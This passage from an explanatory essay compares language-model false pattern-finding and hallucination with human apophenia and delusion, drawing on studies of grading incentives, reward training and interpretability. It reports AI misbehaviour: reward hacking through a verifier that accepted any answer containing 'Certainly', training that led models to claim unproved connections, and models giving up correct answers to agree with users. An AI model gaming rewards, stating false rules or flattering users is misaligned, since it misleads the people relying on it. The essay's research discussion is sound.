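The input in the rating task is less random. In one scenario, the families of the owners of three construction companies all stay at the same bed and breakfast. All three companies then raise their prices drastically, and a shareholder in one of them makes a lot of money. Participants rate to what extent the visits may be connected to the shareholder's earnings. The paper again treats 4 ("uncertain") as the correct answer. But competitors who meet and then all raise their prices are behaving as a price-fixing cartel would, so a rating of 5 or 6 isn't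 obviously a mistake.

Ratings on this task varied widely between models, from 4.14 for a distilled version of Llama to 6.46 for Llama 4 Scout. The models did respond to evidence. In a control with four models, ratings fell to about 2.6 when the supposed cause came after its effect, and rose to at least 6.6 when records showed a real connection. Eight further scenarios gave similar results but have the same weakness as the original two. In one, a rival restaurant's manager speaks to the health inspector shortly before the participant's restaurant fails its inspection.

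The models' average rating was therefore higher than people's, which was also above 4. It is harder to say whether the models' ratings were too high, because nobody knows how often such events are really connected. Experimenters could avoid this problem by generating the events independently, as Ishikawa and colleagues did with numbers.

Asking the models to think step by step narrowed the gap between people and models from 31 to 20 percentage points in the choice of teammate and from 9 to 6 points in the choice of shares. It also lowered the models' ratings of connections from about 24% to 11% above the human average.

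### Changing the model's internal signals

The experimenters also tried to reduce these tendencies by changing the internal signals of three of the models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal signals into many separate features. They recorded these features with and without a reminder to reason carefully, such as an instruction to compare only proportions. They then picked the ten features that the reminder changed most and added those changes to the model's signals while it answered without the reminder.

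In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this raised choices of the smaller animal group from 17% to 35% and lowered the average rating of connections from 5.94 to 4.48. The other two models' results changed in the same direction on both tasks.

The controls cast doubt on whether the experimenters had found the specific source of the illusion. Changing ten randomly picked features raised choices of the smaller group to 29%, an increase about two-thirds as large as the full effect, and lowered the rating to 5.31, a drop a little over 40% as large. If the chosen features controlled the illusion, reversing the changes to them should have made it stronger, but the results barely moved (19% and 5.98), and 37 answers became unusable.

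Lower ratings are also not necessarily more accurate. The intervention lowered the distilled Llama model's rating from 4.14, which was close to the supposedly correct 4, to 3.80. A model that had only become less likely to see connections would show the same drop. Ruling this out would require showing that the altered model still gave high ratings when the records proved a connection.

### How grading can reward a guess

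Neither experiment changed how a model was trained, so neither shows where the behaviour came from. Ishikawa and colleagues suspect it comes from an "implicit compulsion" to answer whatever is asked. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain how grading could produce such a compulsion.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0. A model that is right with probability p expects p points from guessing and none from admitting ignorance, so it should always guess, however small p is. If a wrong answer instead costs k points, the expected score from guessing is

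p − k(1 − p),

which is above zero only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). With a penalty of 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 9, more than 90%.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold for answering in each question. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine marked answers as either right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its rubric could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a falsehood. A version of the paper appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

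A benchmark measures a finished model and does not train it, so OpenAI's research summary *Why language models hallucinate* says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Evaluations can cause them indirectly if developers keep whichever model scores best. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can cause them more directly, because its reward often scores answers the same way benchmarks do.

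If two of eight answers to a question are right, five are wrong and one is "I don't know", GRPO gives the right answers an advantage of +1.73 and the other six −0.58. Training therefore pushes the model away from answering "I don't know" as strongly as from answering falsely. If none of the eight is right, they all get the same reward and nothing changes, so under this scheme the model cannot learn to guess from questions with no right answer. It would have to learn to guess on hard questions, where guesses sometimes succeed, and then do the same on impossible ones.

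The argument needs an extra step to cover random series, where "random" is the correct answer rather than an admission of ignorance. A grader who set random series and accepted that answer would reward it. Right-or-wrong marking therefore encourages false rules only if nearly all the series in training have a rule, so that "random" almost never earns a point. That seems likely for puzzles, since puzzle writers normally have a solution in mind, but Ishikawa and colleagues did not examine the models' training data.

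The same imbalance could produce the habit without any rewards. If number puzzles in ordinary text nearly always have a rule, a model that learns to predict such text will learn to supply one. Kalai and colleagues argue that false statements begin at this stage. They consider facts such as birthdays, which no pattern can predict. If a fifth of such facts in a large body of training text appear only once, a base model whose probabilities match its accuracy will give false answers about them at least about a fifth of the time. Rewards can then reduce or increase these errors.

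### Before and after training on rewards

Kalai and colleagues reproduce a comparison of GPT-4's confidence and accuracy on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. Its confidence matched its accuracy well before the training and less well afterwards. This is evidence that the training affected confidence, but it does not show which rewards were responsible or whether any were mistaken.

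Unanswerable questions are closer to random series. Bottman and Oblomkov describe a 2025 study by Song and colleagues in which reinforcement learning made models less likely to refuse unanswerable mathematics problems. Adding such problems to the training and rewarding refusals only on them restored the refusals. We would expect this if the original rewards had encouraged guessing.

Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments provide the best evidence that rewards can make a model report a connection that does not exist. In a harder version of their logic task, a model initially gave the honest verdict on 94.2% of the statements that did not follow from the given facts and rules. During training, the average reward was about 9% higher for claiming without proof that a statement followed than for trying to show that it did not. When the reward for trying came at random, this small difference raised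 the false alarm rate to nearly 100%, and all three runs ended with the honest verdict on at most 0.2% of those statements.

The models could apparently still tell the cases apart. For a simpler version of the task, Bottman and Oblomkov built a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal signals, before training on rewards began. They later applied it unchanged to ten models that had come to make the false claim almost every time. Given one statement that followed and one that did not, the probe still ranked them correctly 92% to 99% of the time. However, the signals for most of the statements that did not follow had shifted past the probe's original cut-off. Training had changed the models' readiness to claim a connection much more than their sensitivity to one. Permission to say "random" revealed something similar in the number experiment.

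These results show that rewards can cause false reports, but not that they did so in GPT-4.1 or Llama 3.3. The experimenters deliberately rewarded unproved claims, and they used a 3-billion-parameter model on artificial logic problems. Each problem also had a definite answer that the model could work out, so the input was not random.

Rewards can also produce the opposite error. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a small model on school mathematics, giving it 1 point for a correct answer, nothing for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. When the model answered, it was right 70.1% of the time, so the formula above suggests that answering raises the average score only while the penalty is below about 2.3. With a penalty of about 9, two runs ended with the model saying "I don't know" on at least 80% of the test problems, including many it could have solved. With a penalty of about 3, slightly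 above the threshold, the model kept answering in one run. Punishing false patterns too severely might likewise produce a model that calls everything random.

Rewarding calibrated confidence may remove the need to choose a penalty. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* describes a method that trains models to give a calibrated estimate of their confidence with each answer. One way to do this is to subtract from the reward the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A false rule then lowers the reward by 0.81 if stated with 90% confidence, but by only 0.01 if stated with 10% confidence.

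None of these comparisons tested a model on random numbers before and after training on rewards. Feedback is a plausible but unproven cause of the false rules, and the leading wording of the request and the training text remain strong alternative explanations.

An experiment could separate these causes by training three copies of one base model on number puzzles. The first copy would train only on puzzles that have a rule. The second would also train on random series and be rewarded for identifying them as random. The third would train on the same mixture as the second, but with a faulty verifier that sometimes accepted a confident false rule. The experiment would then test all three copies and the base model on ordered and random series, using leading and neutral questions. The results would show how much each reward scheme added to the tendency and whether it changed the model's criterion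 or its sensitivity.

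## The comparison with apophenia

A person who finds rules in random numbers may be showing apophenia. Whether the word also fits a language model depends on its definition, which has changed a lot since the German psychiatrist Klaus Conrad introduced the word in 1958.

### From revelation to false positive

Conrad, an army doctor early in the Second World War, described the early stages of schizophrenia among soldiers, according to *Theory of the remission process of schizophrenia (Nakai)*. He called the period before a delusion forms the trema, after an actor's tension before going on stage. During this period, *Do delusions have and give meaning?* explains, everything that happens may begin to seem directed against the patient. In the next stage, apophany, the meaning of these events comes to the patient as a revelation, which relieves the sense of doom. English-language writers usually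 condense this into a two-part definition: seeing connections without grounds, and feeling that they are abnormally meaningful.

Brugger uses the term more broadly to include healthy people who see order in random configurations, whether or not the order strikes them as a revelation. Psychologists can therefore treat apophenia as a trait everyone has to some degree. *The neuromodulator of exploration* cites studies in which people with more of this trait reported more meaningful patterns in noisy or random images.

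Blain, Longenecker and colleagues (2020), in *Apophenia as the Disposition to False Positives*, define apophenia as a tendency to make false-positive errors. They measured it in two samples from the general population. In one, 1,193 people identified digits, recognised emotions and did a task on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think or intend. In the other, 195 people did a listening task and a word-association task. Both groups also answered questionnaires about openness, which covers imagination and creativity, and psychoticism, which covers mild forms of psychotic symptoms. People who scored higher on these traits made more false-positive errors, whether or not the analysis controlled for intelligence.

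In the preprint, Blain, Longenecker and colleagues (2019) estimated standardised paths of 0.68 to 0.94 from the two traits to apophenia, where 1 would be close to a perfect relation. These paths connect underlying variables that a statistical model infers from several measures, so the correlation between a questionnaire and any single task would normally be much lower.

The traits were not associated with false negatives. If they only made people readier to report a pattern, people who scored higher should also have missed fewer real ones. Suppose two people both detect 80% of real signals, but one has a false alarm rate of 10% and the other 30%. The second person is readier to report, with a criterion of −0.16 against 0.22, but is also less sensitive, with a d′ of 1.37 against 2.12. Apophenia in this sense therefore seems to involve more than a lax criterion, unless misses were too rare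 for a difference to show.

### When false alarms pay

In 2009, the biologists Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko worked out when natural selection favours treating one event as a sign of another. In its simplest form, their condition is

p · b > c,

where p is the probability that the sign is genuine, b is the benefit of responding when it is, and c is the cost of responding.

Suppose predators cause 2% of the rustles that an animal hears. Running away uses 1 unit of energy, and staying when there is a predator loses 100. Running prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 100 = 2 units, which is more than it uses, so the animal should run every time, even though 98% of its alarms will be false. If predators caused only 0.5% of rustles, it should never run and would have no false alarms. If they caused 90%, it should always run, and only 10% of its alarms would be false. So false alarms are most common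 when the connection is real but fairly weak.

An animal that can partly tell the rustles apart does better. With a d′ of 1.5 and predators again behind 2% of rustles, it runs from 89% of predators and 39% of harmless rustles at its best criterion. If the loss from staying with a predator were only 10 units, an animal with the same hearing would do best to run from 35% of predators and 3% of harmless rustles.

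Foster and Kokko also showed that selection can favour responses to signs that never mean anything. If predators cause 4% of the rustles in grass and none of those in dry leaves, an animal that cannot tell these two equally common sounds apart faces an average risk of 2%, so it should run from both.

The nearest equivalent of these costs for a language model is the scoring scheme. The right-or-wrong grading that Kalai and colleagues criticise makes c zero, so guessing is always worthwhile. The inequality concerns behaviour, not belief. An animal can run without being sure there is a predator, and a model can supply a rule without believing the series is ordered. The argument also shows only that false alarms can be beneficial, which is not evidence that human apophenia evolved for this reason.

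### Random feedback and lack of control

One well-known experiment used random feedback to make people see false patterns. In *Lacking control increases illusory pattern perception* (2008), Jennifer Whitson and Adam Galinsky asked some participants to work out a concept from a computer's feedback on their guesses, but the feedback was unrelated to the guesses. The participants then looked at grainy pictures, only some of which contained an object. Those who had received random feedback reported more objects in the empty pictures, but were no better at finding the real ones. In other experiments, Whitson and Galinsky asked people to recall a situation they could not control, and reported similar effects on superstition and belief in conspiracies.

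Later studies have given this effect little support. Michiel van Elk and Paul Lodder tried several ways of reducing people's sense of control and stated their result in the title of their 2018 paper, *Experimental manipulations of personal control do not increase illusory pattern perception*. A 2020 meta-analysis by Ana Stojanov and Jamin Halberstadt found little evidence that lack of control increases conspiracy beliefs in general. The original effect may be small, limited to certain circumstances, or absent.

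Even if the effect is real, it is a poor guide to what random rewards do to a model. Whitson and Galinsky propose that people who feel they lack control look for order to regain it. Random rewards change a model's parameters directly, so we can explain the result without such a motive. A closer comparison would be to train a model on random rewards for one task and then ask it about random number series.

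*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* takes its tasks from Whitson and Galinsky's work but does not try to vary anyone's sense of control. The failed replications therefore don't count against its comparison of people and models, though that comparison has other problems.

### How people and models compare

False alarms are easy to define for both people and models if the experimenter generates the noise. In *A False-Positive Detection Bias as a Function of State and Trait Schizotypy* (2014), Grant, Balser and colleagues showed 131 healthy people 216 strings of 15 letters. Each string contained a word, a non-word or only random letters. Reporting a word in random letters is a false alarm, much like giving a rule for random numbers. But the researchers asked these participants whether they had seen a word, whereas the original request in the number-series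 study presupposed a pattern.

Letting the models answer "random" reduced their false alarms without making them less likely to report obvious patterns. Ishikawa and colleagues found that average success stayed at 100% on arithmetic series and rose from 98.8% to 99.8% on geometric series and from 85.4% to 88.4% on difference series.

A stricter criterion should still make the models miss some patterns that are harder to spot, and it did. With permission, the models called about 14% of the quasi-ordered series random, compared with none before. If we count every answer other than "random" as a report of a pattern and pool the five models, c moves from about −2.2 to −0.2, while d′ falls only from about 2.2 to 1.8. The earlier values are rough, because z is infinite for a hit rate of 100% and needs a conventional correction. Even so, most of the change was in the criterion. Gemini 2.5 Flash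 is again an exception.

This differs from Blain and colleagues' finding that people with more false alarms did not have fewer misses. The two results do not conflict, because Blain and colleagues compared different people, while the result here compares the same models under different instructions. A direct comparison would require giving many models the same neutral question and checking whether those with more false alarms also had fewer misses.

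Blain and colleagues could treat apophenia as a trait because false positives on different tasks had something in common. There is little sign of this in the nine models that *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* tested. If we rank the models by the strength of the supposed illusion in each task, the rank correlations are:

| Tasks | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
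| **Choice of teammate and choice of shares** | 0.30 |
| **Choice of teammate and rating of connections** | 0.05 |
| **Choice of shares and rating of connections** | −0.17 |

GPT-3.5 had the strongest preference for the larger group in both choice tasks, but the second-lowest ratings of connections between events. With nine models, a correlation would need to be about 0.7 to be convincing, so this comparison could have missed a moderate common tendency. The choice tasks also have a doubtful baseline, so they may measure something other than illusions. But for now, a high false-alarm rate on one task is no reason to call a model apophenic in general.

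The content of the false patterns might be a better point of comparison. In *Creative, yet not unique?*, Rominger, Papousek and colleagues showed people random arrangements. Creative people and believers in the paranormal both saw more of the meanings that other participants also saw, but only the believers saw more unique meanings. Experimenters could apply the same distinction to models by checking whether a false rule recurs across models and repeated runs. A recurring rule would point to something the models have in common, such as the puzzles in their training text, while rules that changed each time would suggest that the models were improvising. Ishikawa and colleagues list odd rules but not how often each one recurred, so their list does not settle this.

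None of these experiments measured anything like Conrad's sense of revelation. A model may state a false rule confidently, but it can pick up that tone from its training text, since people often write confidently about patterns. The rules also lacked the personal significance that Conrad's patients found in events. An experiment could test whether explaining one random series makes a model more likely to explain the next, as a patient may find meaning in one event after another. A positive result would show a similarity in behaviour but would not establish whether the model felt anything.

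Under Blain and colleagues' definition, a model can therefore show apophenia on a particular task, but there is no evidence that one has shown it in Conrad's sense. *From human apophenia research to AI hallucination mitigation* goes further and claims that human apophenia "closely parallels" AI hallucination, so that understanding one may offer solutions to the other. The paper's support includes a four-step prompting method that reduced failures from seven out of seven to two out of seven. The method calls for humility, evidence, verification and calibrated confidence, which would be sensible whether or not the two errors had a common cause. Its main example, a set of invented citations, does not involve a false pattern.

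### Faces in objects and in noise

Face pareidolia, seeing a face in a cloud or a piece of toast, is a visual form of apophenia. It is common in healthy people, although psychiatrists once regarded it as an early symptom of psychosis. Rhesus monkeys also look longer at objects with face-like features.

In *Seeing Faces in Things* (2024), Hamilton, Stent and colleagues tested whether face detectors respond in the same way. They collected about 5,000 photographs of objects in which people see faces, and marked the faces. They then tested two versions of RetinaFace, a program that finds human faces, and trained them further on various kinds of face. The table shows average precision, which accounts for both missed faces and wrong detections. A perfect detector would score 100%.

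| Further training | MobileNet version | ResNet50 version |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| **Human faces** | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| **Animal faces** | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| **Faces in objects** | 33.9% | 27.1% |
| **Animal faces and faces in objects** | 36.4% | 31.7% |

Detectors trained only on human faces missed most of the faces that people saw. Lowering the detection threshold did not solve the problem, so the detectors were insensitive to the resemblance, not just set too strictly. Most of the models in the number-series study instead had a lax criterion.

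Training on animal faces helped more than any other change except training on faces in objects. Hamilton and colleagues report that it closed about half of the gap between training on human faces and training on faces in objects. This is true of the ResNet50 version, but the MobileNet figure is only 29%. The result shows that a detector trained on a broader range of faces responds to more objects. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that people see faces in things partly because our ancestors needed to recognise animals. The result is compatible with that explanation but does not test it.

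These detections also may not be false alarms. Someone who sees a face in a coffee stain usually knows that it is a stain, so they would say yes if asked whether it looks like a face and no if asked whether someone is there. A detector gives only one answer, whose meaning depends on its training. After Hamilton and colleagues trained it to find faces in objects, marking the stain was correct. Annotators also judged only 47% of the faces accidental, and a face that a designer put on a toy or a mug is not a pattern in noise.

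Images made of random noise avoid this difficulty. Hamilton and colleagues predicted that people would see the most faces in noise with a medium amount of detail. One version of their argument assumes that a face needs four features, each appearing once in the right region and nowhere else. If each kind of feature turns up at random λ times per region on average, the probability of a face is

λ⁴ · e^(−16λ).

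The probability is highest when λ is 0.25, at about one in 14,000. It falls to about one in 356,000 when λ is 0.05, because there are too few features, and to about one in 9 million when λ is 1, because there are too many in the wrong places.

People and the detectors that had received further training both reported the most faces at a medium level of detail. This similarity in behaviour is weak evidence of a similar mechanism, because the formula predicts such a peak for almost anything that looks for several features in a certain arrangement.

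Partly ordered input had a comparable effect in the number-series study. When the models were told they could answer "random", they gave contradictory or otherwise incorrect explanations for 44% of the random series that always increased and 22% of the fully random ones. With the original request, the figures were 65% and 73%, so the effect depended on the wording of the request.

Comparing each face-like region with scrambled or faceless input can show what a model is responding to. *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (2026) uses 4,536 of the same photographs and compares each face-like region with three controls from the same photograph that lack its arrangement. It also varies how the request describes the possible answers. If a model answered "human" as often for the controls as for the face-like region, that answer would not depend on the arrangement and might just reflect a bias toward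 "human".

### False patterns seen by researchers

People who study models are also prone to apophenia, so some of the structure they report may exist only in their interpretation. *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024) raises this objection to claims that models are approaching artificial general intelligence. It cites research in which people saw stories in the random movements of shapes, and even people with statistical training saw relationships in randomly generated data.

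They mainly criticize a 2023 paper by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who used a probe to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the internal signals of language models such as Llama 2. Many readers took the resulting map as a sign that the model understood the world.

Altmeyer and colleagues produced a rough map from a small network that had never been trained. They gave it noisy coordinates for places in ten countries, along with many random features, and fitted a probe to its internal signals. The probe then predicted the coordinates of held-out places. As with the untrained BERT network, being able to read information from a network's signals does not prove that the network learned it.

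The comparison does less damage to Gurnee and Tegmark's result than it appears to, because the untrained network received the coordinates as input. The noise typically shifted them by no more than about 5 degrees, which is small for places as far apart as Argentina and France. Llama 2 received only names, so a probe could recover a map only by using what the model learned about them in training, or clues in their spelling. A stricter control would put the same names through a copy of Llama 2 with random parameters. If the probe recovered a much more accurate map from the trained model, that map would be a product of training, though this would not show whether the model understood geography.

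Altmeyer and colleagues' experiment with inflation is more persuasive. They fitted probes to a language model that other researchers had trained to classify statements by the US Federal Reserve. The probes could predict inflation to some extent, though not significantly better than a simple forecast from past values. Altmeyer and colleagues then wrote sentences in the style of a central bank about rising and falling numbers of birds. The probes predicted higher inflation when the sentences described more birds and lower inflation when they described fewer, though the effect was somewhat weaker than for sentences about prices.

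The probes had therefore found something real, such as the difference between words for rising and falling. But a researcher who had tested only sentences about prices might have misread this as evidence that the model understood the economy. The probes responded less strongly to birds, so they may also have detected some information specific to prices.

Researchers often use a language model to interpret features inside another model, and the interpreting model can make the same mistake. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this practice on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from each model. Another language model read text that activated a feature and wrote an explanation of the feature. It then had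 to use the explanation to identify which of the marked words in other examples activated the feature.

Heap and colleagues repeated this after replacing Pythia's parameters with random numbers of the same average size and spread. For the largest model, explanations of the randomised network's features scored about as well as explanations of the trained network's features. In another control, they kept the trained parameters but replaced each word's representation with new random numbers every time the word appeared, and scores fell almost to chance.

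The low scores with random words show that the method does not give convincing explanations for everything. But the high scores with random parameters show that a good explanation can describe something that training did not create. Features in the randomised networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens. "Responds to the word *river*" could accurately explain such a feature, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network had learned a concept. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, but the explanation scores did not reflect this difference.

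Other studies found clearer differences. Trenton Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 that explanation scores distinguished trained single-layer networks from random ones, and Adam Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap in their smaller models. They recommend routine comparison with random networks and better measures of how abstract a feature is, but they do not deny that trained models contain features worth finding.

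*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* reports that, in the teammate task, features related to good behaviour were more than twice as active in total as those related to bad behaviour, and links this to an exaggerated impression of the larger group. But the text described 27 good acts and 12 bad ones, a ratio of 2.25, and the paper's measure adds up activity over the whole text, so a network with no illusion could also produce a ratio above 2. The number of acts can't explain why the ratio fell when the prompt included a reminder to reason carefully. Running both prompts through a randomised copy of the model would show how much of that fall came from the extra words alone.

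## The comparison with delusion

The DSM defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". *An Echo Chamber of One* notes that the ICD-11 also requires that the belief not be normal in the person's culture. A model's error may not last like a delusion, since the model can give a false rule for one number series and then answer the next question sensibly. The "delusional bias" of Q-learning and the "auto-suggestive delusions" of language models need not be fixed either.

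The delusions that some chatbot users develop are a separate subject, because a person holds those beliefs, even if a chatbot encouraged them.

### What makes a belief a delusion

Neither manual's definition requires a delusion to be false, though researchers often describe delusions as fixed, false beliefs. Suppose a man becomes certain that his wife is unfaithful because a neighbour has parked on the wrong side of the street. If she happens to be having an affair, his belief is true, but the parked car is still no evidence for it.

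Certainty is not a reliable criterion for delusion either. The psychiatrist Karl Jaspers listed certainty, resistance to correction and impossible content as outward signs of delusion. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* points out that a delusion can lack any of these signs, and that relying on them makes it hard to distinguish delusions from religious experiences, conspiracy theories and superstition.

A fixed delusion can still change to accommodate evidence against it. People with the Capgras delusion believe that an impostor has replaced someone close to them. *Prediction error, ketamine and psychosis* (Corlett, Honey and Fletcher, 2016) describes how a patient who sees relatives hug the supposed impostor might conclude that the relatives are part of the deception.

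The cultural exception is awkward to apply to a language model, because the closest thing a model has to a culture is its training text. A model that repeats a misconception found thousands of times in its training text has learned it from that text, much as a child learns the beliefs of a village. By analogy with the ICD-11, only false claims with little support in the training text would be candidates for delusion.

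### Misplaced importance

In 2003, the psychiatrist Shitij Kapur proposed that delusions begin when dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, marks the wrong things as important. Dopamine normally helps people notice what experience has taught them to want or avoid. *Striatal Activity is Associated with Deficits of Cognitive Control and Aberrant Salience* summarizes Kapur's account as saying that in psychosis, the brain releases dopamine whether or not such things are present. Whatever the person is seeing or thinking about at that moment, such as a passing car's number plate, may then seem significant. Kapur described delusions as "a cognitive effort by the patient to make sense of these aberrantly salient experiences" (quoted in *Psychometric investigation of the French version of the Aberrant Salience Inventory (ASI)*).

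This resembles a feedback error because dopamine is also involved in learning which events predict a reward. *Are persistent delusions in schizophrenia associated with aberrant salience?* describes the related hypothesis that psychotic symptoms reflect abnormal associations between stimuli and rewards.

There is behavioural evidence that irrelevant things seem more important to people who have psychosis or are at high risk of it. People normally pay less attention to a stimulus that has repeatedly meant nothing, and *Cognition-Emotion Dysinteraction in Schizophrenia* reports that this effect is weaker in psychosis. *Longitudinal alterations in motivational salience processing in ultra-high-risk subjects for psychosis* cites a study in which patients with prominent delusions rated irrelevant stimuli as more likely to bring a reward than other patients did. People at high risk of psychosis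 also gave irrelevant features more importance than healthy people did, especially if their abnormal beliefs were more severe.

There is also evidence for dopamine's role. Patients with schizophrenia produce more dopamine in the striatum, a region involved in reward learning, and release more after taking amphetamine, according to *Hippocampal Hyperactivity as a Druggable Circuit-Level Origin of Aberrant Salience in Schizophrenia*. Most antipsychotic drugs block the D2 type of dopamine receptor. But *Current Concepts and Treatments of Schizophrenia* notes that clozapine binds rather weakly to that receptor, yet is very effective in patients with treatment-resistant schizophrenia. D2-blocking drugs do not resolve the symptoms of up to half of patients, according to *Different learning aberrations relate to delusion-like beliefs with different contents*.

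The larger gap concerns why delusions persist. *A review and integration of models on delusion maintenance* (Lincoln, Romberg and colleagues, 2026) found that salience theories have no explanation of their own for this.

### Surprise at ordinary events

A prediction error is the difference between what someone expected and what happened. In simple models of learning, a belief moves by a fraction of that error:

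new belief = old belief + w · (evidence − old belief), where

w = precision of the evidence / (precision of the evidence + precision of the old belief).

Precision is one divided by the variance, so w is large when the evidence seems reliable and the old belief seems vague. In 2007, Corlett, Honey and Fletcher proposed that delusions form when the brain signals prediction errors inappropriately or too strongly. Ordinary events then seem to show that something has changed, and the delusion explains the apparent change. Lincoln and colleagues place work by Fletcher and Chris Frith in the same group of theories.

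In one experiment, people learned which foods caused allergic reactions while a scanner recorded activity in the right prefrontal cortex. *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* explains that healthy people showed much more activity when an outcome contradicted their prediction than when it confirmed it. The difference was smaller in people with delusions. Corlett and colleagues report that the abnormal responses were related to the severity of the delusions, and that healthy volunteers given ketamine showed a very similar pattern.

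The same patients also had abnormal responses in a task about rewards, but only the prefrontal signal in the task about causes tracked their delusions. This weakens the comparison with reward-based training, although other teams have linked delusions to abnormal signals in the striatum. A review by Griffiths and colleagues criticised some of the experiments but judged the evidence broadly supportive, according to a reply by Corlett and Fletcher, *Delusions and prediction error* (2015).

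### Expectations that outweigh evidence

A third group of theories holds that people with psychosis rely too heavily on what they already expect. In 2017, Albert Powers and colleagues repeatedly paired a checkerboard pattern with a faint tone, then showed the pattern without the tone more and more often. Everyone confidently reported hearing some tones that never sounded, but people with a history of hallucinations reported them much more often, as *Computerized Assessment of Psychosis Risk* explains. In a computational model of their answers, this came from over-reliance on prior belief. *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations* reports that a later study found a similar effect in people at high risk of psychosis.

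This experiment concerns hallucinations rather than delusions, and its results have other possible explanations. *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech* cites studies suggesting that some people expect to hear speech in any noisy signal, regardless of what they learned in an experiment. *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability* simulated observers who were slow to update their beliefs, which is one way to represent strong expectations, but these simulations failed the paper's criteria for a promising explanation of hallucinations.

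Strong expectations also seem to conflict with the prediction-error account. Suppose belief in a plot runs from 0 to 1 and starts at 0. A strange event points to 1, and an ordinary event the next day points to 0. If errors carry too much weight, with w at 0.8, the belief rises to 0.80 and then drops to 0.16. If old beliefs carry too much weight, with w at 0.2, it rises to only 0.20 and then falls to 0.16. Either way, it has almost gone by the second day. For the belief to form quickly and last, w has to fall. If w is 0.8 on the first day and 0.2 on the second, the belief ends at 0.64.

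Corlett and colleagues acknowledge that their 2007 model did not explain why delusions resist change, since it described people who update their beliefs too readily. Lincoln and colleagues describe two ways to reconcile the accounts. Different mechanisms may operate while a delusion forms and after the person has adopted it, or weak expectations in perception may exist alongside strong expectations in more abstract beliefs.

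Some evidence supports the second proposal. *Individual differences in belief updating and phasic arousal are related to psychosis* found that psychosis-prone people held on more strongly to their initial beliefs, whereas earlier studies of visual illusions suggested weak perceptual expectations. *Predictive Inference Alterations in Psychosis Proneness Show Task‐Dependent Signatures* also found that the effects of psychosis proneness do not lie on a single scale from weak to strong expectations. But a theory that allows both weak and strong expectations can fit almost any result unless it specifies in advance which kind of expectation a task measures.

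### From a faulty signal to a fixed belief

The salience and prediction-error accounts suggest the following sequence for a trained model:

1. A teaching signal misfires.
2. Irrelevant features gain weight.
3. An explanation forms.
4. The explanation resists correction.

Teaching signals certainly misfire in training, which can give weight to irrelevant features. This clearly happened with the verifier that accepted any answer containing "Certainly", and probably with the reward that favoured goblins.

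In Kapur's account, however, the fault is in the brain's own signal, while the outside world is normal. In the "Certainly" experiment, the verifier supplied the wrong signal and the training algorithm used it as designed. The signal in Kapur's account is also closer to random error, because it does not depend on the stimulus, whereas the "Certainly" habit came from systematic error. Clipping may be a closer match to Kapur's account, since it is part of the training algorithm, though it favoured habits that the model already had.

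There is little evidence for the next step, in which the model forms an explanation. The "Certainly" model learned to use a word, not to claim that the word made its arithmetic correct. Models do invent explanations for random number series, but no experiment has traced those explanations to a feature that faulty training had made important. Bottman and Oblomkov's training did produce false claims, but it rewarded those claims directly.

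An experimenter could test whether faulty rewards lead to false explanations by rewarding a model for mentioning the colours of objects in arithmetic problems, then asking it which details affected the answers to new problems. If the model gave a false reason why colour mattered, and a copy trained with correct rewards did not, the faulty rewards would have led to the false explanation.

Theories of why delusions persist offer a closer parallel with feedback. Lincoln and colleagues found 74 models that address the question, though only two focused on it. In several of them, finding an explanation brings relief, which reinforces the explanation whether or not it is correct. Similarly, right-or-wrong grading encourages a trained model to guess.

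In other models of delusion, avoidance maintains the belief. Someone who stays at home out of fear never finds out that the street is safe. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, a model gets almost no feedback on an alternative answer that it has almost stopped producing. These parallels are real, but they are not specific to psychosis, because relief and avoidance can also maintain a phobia in someone who knows that the fear is exaggerated.

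Corlett and colleagues suggest that recalling a delusion may strengthen it, even when someone recalls it to question it. They tested a related idea by teaching people new associations and prompting them to recall these a day later. Recall under ketamine strengthened the memories more than recall under a placebo. A language model's parameters do not change when it repeats a claim in conversation, so this mechanism could apply only if developers trained the model on its own repeated claims.

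### Correction in a conversation and correction of the weights

A language model can reject a correction during a conversation, or it can agree that a rule is false and then repeat the rule in the next conversation. The second can happen because evidence in a conversation changes the text the model reads but not its parameters, also called weights. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* calls a state "lasting" if it survives a fresh start, meaning a new conversation with nothing carried over. After a fresh start, no trace of the correction remains for the model to resist, so repeating the rule only looks like stubbornness. A person with a delusion, by contrast, may remember yesterday's argument and still reject it.

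Within a conversation, models often give up claims too easily, unlike people with delusions. *An Echo Chamber of One* cites a test on mathematical and medical questions in which models abandoned a correct answer to agree with a user's incorrect belief about 15% of the time. The paper links this tendency to RLHF, in which human raters make a well-known systematic error by preferring answers that match their own beliefs.

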